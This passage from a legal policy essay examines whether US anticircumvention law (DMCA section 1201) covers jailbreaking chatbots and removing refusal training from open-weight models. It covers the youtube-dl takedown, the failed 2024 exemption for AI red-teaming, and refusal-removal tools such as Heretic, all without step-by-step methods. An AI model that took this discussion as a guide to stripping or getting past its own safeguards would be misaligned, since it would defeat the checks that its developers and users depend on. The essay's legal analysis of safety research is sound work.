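On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, told GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a free program for downloading online videos, along with copies in other people's repositories. The RIAA argued that the program got past YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that hides the address of each video file. It also pointed to the project's test files, which named songs by Taylor Swift, Justin Timberlake and Icona Pop. GitHub removed the program, and supporters began posting more copies.

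The DMCA protects hosts that remove infringing copies after a complaint, and it lets the uploader answer with a counter-notice. The RIAA's complaint about youtube-dl fit this procedure poorly, because the software was not a copy of anyone's song. The law sets out no equivalent procedure for circumvention tools, so GitHub had to decide for itself how to treat the complaint.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied for the program's maintainers. It argued that YouTube sends the instructions for solving the cipher to every visitor's browser, and that youtube-dl follows them without a password or secret key. It also described lawful uses, such as saving evidence of human rights abuses. The maintainers removed the tests that used copyrighted songs, and GitHub restored the program on 16 November, a little over three weeks after removing it.

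GitHub then changed its process. Engineers and lawyers now review each circumvention claim, and the owner normally gets a chance to respond or change the code before GitHub removes the project. If the claim remains ambiguous, GitHub leaves the project up. It also put $1 million into a defence fund for developers, which later paid for a legal fellowship at Stanford. This would be a good example for Hugging Face to follow, since its removals of uncensored models are hard to explain. But the review costs money, and it works best when the dispute is about how a program operates. Engineers can determine whether a program solves a cipher much more easily than whether a model is too dangerous to host.

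Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* reports that several courts, including two in 2026, have let claims over the rolling cipher go ahead without deciding whether getting past it is illegal. In 2023, a Hamburg court ruled against the company that hosted youtube-dl's website. American courts may eventually find the program GitHub restored unlawful, but millions of people have been able to use it in the meantime.

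### The AI research exemption that failed in 2024

In the exemption cycle that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for permission to get past locks on generative AI models to study their biases. Others wanted a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research, including research on sexual images, copyright infringement and other harmful output. They included HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group), and academics including Klyman and Longpre, who had also proposed the safe harbours. In a memo on the *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the council and the academics stressed that the exemption should cover more than security and safety research.

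The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in praise of such research. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the exemption itself. It favoured one similar to the existing exemption for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

The opponents included the groups that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that an exemption for anything containing AI would eventually cover disc players. They also argued that getting past a chatbot's safeguards doesn't give anyone more access to a copyrighted work. To get an exemption, researchers had to argue that the law might forbid their work, while groups that usually want the law read broadly argued that it didn't apply.

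At a hearing in April 2024, officials asked the researchers which copyrighted works they had in mind and why their methods counted as circumvention (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024). The answers didn't satisfy the Register, Shira Perlmutter, who recommended refusing the exemption (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). The Librarian refused it that October.

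Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably fair use, but she concluded that section 1201 wasn't preventing it. Researchers were mainly afraid of losing their accounts, and a company could still close an account even if the government granted an exemption. One of her examples was the artist who opened new accounts after repeated suspensions by Midjourney and finished the project.

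She also went through the safeguards one by one and found that the researchers' methods probably weren't circumvention.

| Safeguard | Does it control access to a work? | Do the researchers circumvent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Yes, because users must supply a password or key | No, because they log in with valid details, even if they break the terms of service |
| Rate limits, which cap how often someone can use a service | No, because users only have to refrain from sending too many requests | Probably not, because they slow down or connect from other addresses |
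| Filters, hidden instructions and refusal training | No, because countless prompts get through without any key | Apparently not, because the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt |

Perlmutter also doubted that removing refusals by further training would count as circumvention. She reasoned that refusal training is unlikely to qualify as an effective lock, partly because developers can weaken it by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose.

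Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog, in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the decision was not a judgement on the policy and that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the refusal as good news for this reason. That seems right, because an exemption would have lasted three years and covered only researchers, while Perlmutter's reasoning applies to everyone. But her view doesn't bind a court, so it gives researchers less certainty than an exemption would have. Perlmutter also called parts of the evidence thin and made clear that she wasn't approving breaches of companies' terms.

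Her account of logins poses a problem for Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure keys. She notes that most of the district courts that have considered the question have found that using valid login details without permission isn't circumvention, and a stolen key is still valid. Microsoft's computer-fraud claim doesn't have this problem, so it looks considerably stronger than the company's section 1201 claims.

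Perlmutter invited researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was obstructing them. A new cycle is under way, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names some of them, including captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None of those concerns AI safety research, but the list doesn't cover all ten classes. The Register intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research, which may cover some tests of AI systems.

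### Whether a closed model's safeguards are locks

A developer who sued over a jailbreak would first have to identify the copyrighted work that the filter protects. The software that runs the service is probably copyrighted, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot never sees it. Whether copyright protects the model itself is unsettled, and users of a closed service arguably never reach the model anyway. The filter withholds the model's answers, and American copyright generally doesn't protect text that a machine produced without a human author, so a jailbroken model's recipe for malware usually isn't a copyrighted work. A filter that stops a model from reciting song lyrics more plausibly protects a copyrighted work, though the songwriter rather than the developer would own it.

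Courts have dealt with similar attempts to use section 1201 against conduct other than piracy. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes suits over durable goods, which critics saw as attempts to block competition.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer company sued the maker of a chip that let rival toner cartridges work in its printers. The printer wouldn't run its software until it had exchanged a code with the cartridge. The appeals court found that this exchange didn't control access to the software, because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared the arrangement to locking the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

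*Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) concerned a universal remote control that opened Chamberlain's garage doors. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly handles patents, held that circumvention is illegal only when it has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. Opening one's own garage has no such connection. Under this rule most claims over jailbreaks would fail, because using a jailbroken model to write phishing emails or malware has nothing to do with copying the developer's work.

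*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is much more useful to developers. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, and Blizzard used software called Warden to detect it and disconnect the player. The Ninth Circuit rejected *Chamberlain*'s requirement of a connection to copyright infringement. It held that MDY had broken the trafficking ban because Warden controlled access to the live experience of the game on Blizzard's servers, though not to the game's code or its individual pictures and sounds, which players already had on their computers.

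The courts still disagree about this, as Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Either company could argue that a session with its chatbot resembles a live game, because the session exists only on the company's servers and the company checks users' conduct throughout. Perlmutter's answer, that countless prompts pass the filter without a key, doesn't fully rebut this argument, because nearly every player who wasn't running a forbidden program also got past Warden without a key, and the Ninth Circuit still treated Warden as an effective lock.

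The comparison fails on the question of human authorship. Blizzard's artists and writers created the world that players explored, so copyright could protect it. An AI developer would have to show comparable human authorship in a conversation that its model generates as it goes along, which looks difficult, especially for plain text.

Peter Henderson and the copyright scholar Mark Lemley similarly argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright largely doesn't cover models' parameters or output, and that the DMCA gives developers limited help. Microsoft's lawyers have made the best-known opposing argument, but they combined it with a claim about stolen keys. In 2024, Klyman, Longpre and the other academics suggested only that safeguards could "theoretically" count as locks. The view that section 1201 doesn't cover an ordinary jailbreak therefore has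 better support, although nobody can be sure how the Ninth Circuit would rule.

### Open-weight models

The case for applying section 1201 to safety removal is weaker still. Refusal training affects how a model answers but doesn't restrict access to it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model already has the whole file and can read every number in it, just as the buyer of a Lexmark printer could read the printer's program. In *MDY* too, the claim over the game's code failed because players already had the code.

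A model's refusals almost certainly aren't locks on a copyrighted work, so the trafficking ban doesn't cover a tool like Heretic. If they were, Heretic would meet all three of the ban's tests: its author designed it to remove refusals, it has little other use, and he promoted it for that purpose.

A developer could encrypt its weights so that they run only inside approved software. Anyone who broke the encryption would then be in a legal position much closer to that of the makers of DeCSS, though the developer would still have to establish that it owns a copyright in the weights. Encryption would also remove much of what makes open-weight models useful, since researchers and small companies need to inspect and alter them. A login page on Hugging Face restricts access to some extent, but it doesn't protect copies that someone has already downloaded and republished.

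If a court did decide that refusals are locks, the ruling would affect far more than criminal services. Developers could sue people who published a jailbreak, shared the code behind a safety-removal paper or released a program for testing safeguards. The three-yearly exemptions couldn't protect them, because exemptions don't cover tools. Section 1201 also applies regardless of how dangerous the result is, so it would treat a jailbreak for romantic fiction the same as one for a biological weapon. Congress could write a new law that suits AI better than a stretched reading of Section 1201 would.

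### What the ban stopped

The trafficking ban has worked best against companies that sell a product under their own name. 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software until courts ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed that summer. RealNetworks, a much larger company, launched a DVD copier in 2008, lost a preliminary ruling the next year and abandoned the product in a settlement. Millions of people could still copy DVDs with free software, but they couldn't buy a program from a well-known company, which was probably enough to put off many casual users.

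A legal complaint can also lead a host to remove copies in bulk. In March 2024 the makers of Yuzu, a free program that ran Nintendo Switch games on ordinary computers, agreed to pay Nintendo $2.4 million and shut the project down. A few weeks later, after a complaint from Nintendo, GitHub removed more than 8,500 repositories containing Yuzu's code. That is more than the total number of compressed copies of uncensored models that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face. A large number of copies on one site is therefore a poor reason to think the host can't remove them, as long as the host has a legal demand or a clear rule to act on.

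Other developers continued Yuzu's work elsewhere, just as programmers had with DeCSS. The ban has never eliminated a free program that skilled people wanted to keep. It is hard to say how much piracy the ban prevented, because streaming services arrived during the same period and made it easier to watch films legally. Comparing piracy before and after a takedown would also miss companies that never launched a product because their lawyers advised against it.

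For AI, this record suggests that a trafficking ban would mainly affect registered businesses such as Abliteration.ai. It would have less effect on Heretic's successors, whose developers can work without a company or a bank account. Kriminal's operators already hide from the law, so one more offence would probably make little difference to them.

### What it cost research and repair

The ban harmed research early on. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in music copy protection. The industry had invited the public to try breaking the protection, but then warned the researchers that they could face legal action. Felten's team presented the paper four months later, after the industry said it wouldn't sue. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk on e-book security in Las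 Vegas. A jury acquitted his employer, ElcomSoft, in December 2002.

Neither case ended in a judgement against the researchers, but both gave others reason to avoid the subject. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) describes section 1201 as a serious obstacle to fair use by researchers and creators. Good-faith security research got a broad exemption only in 2015, and its supporters must ask to renew it every three years.

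The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* argues that the effort people put into these requests almost certainly far exceeds the effort put into enforcing the ban on breaking locks, and that Congress should consider reforming or abolishing the ban. The centre offers this as a judgement rather than a measurement. The argument is also about the ban on the act of breaking locks, so it doesn't show that the ban on trafficking in tools does more harm than good.

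The law now reaches well beyond piracy, including to the repair of medical devices. Hospitals and independent technicians currently have an exemption that lets them get past locks on these devices to fix them. Manufacturers challenged it in court and lost again on appeal in September 2026. But in October, after objections from Philips, the trade group AdvaMed and entertainment companies, the Register declined to renew it through the quick procedure. It was the only existing exemption she declined to renew this way. According to Gayed, AdvaMed argued that manufacturers license and sell their servicing software separately from the devices. The repair company Trimedx described having to choose between paying the manufacturer's inflated prices and leaving a device out of use.

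Even if the Librarian renews the exemption, nobody will gain the right to sell repair technicians the tool they need, so each repair company will have to build its own or do without. AI testers would be in much the same position under a trafficking ban whose exceptions covered only acts of circumvention. A university team could lawfully jailbreak a model but couldn't publish the program it used, so other researchers would have a harder time checking the result.
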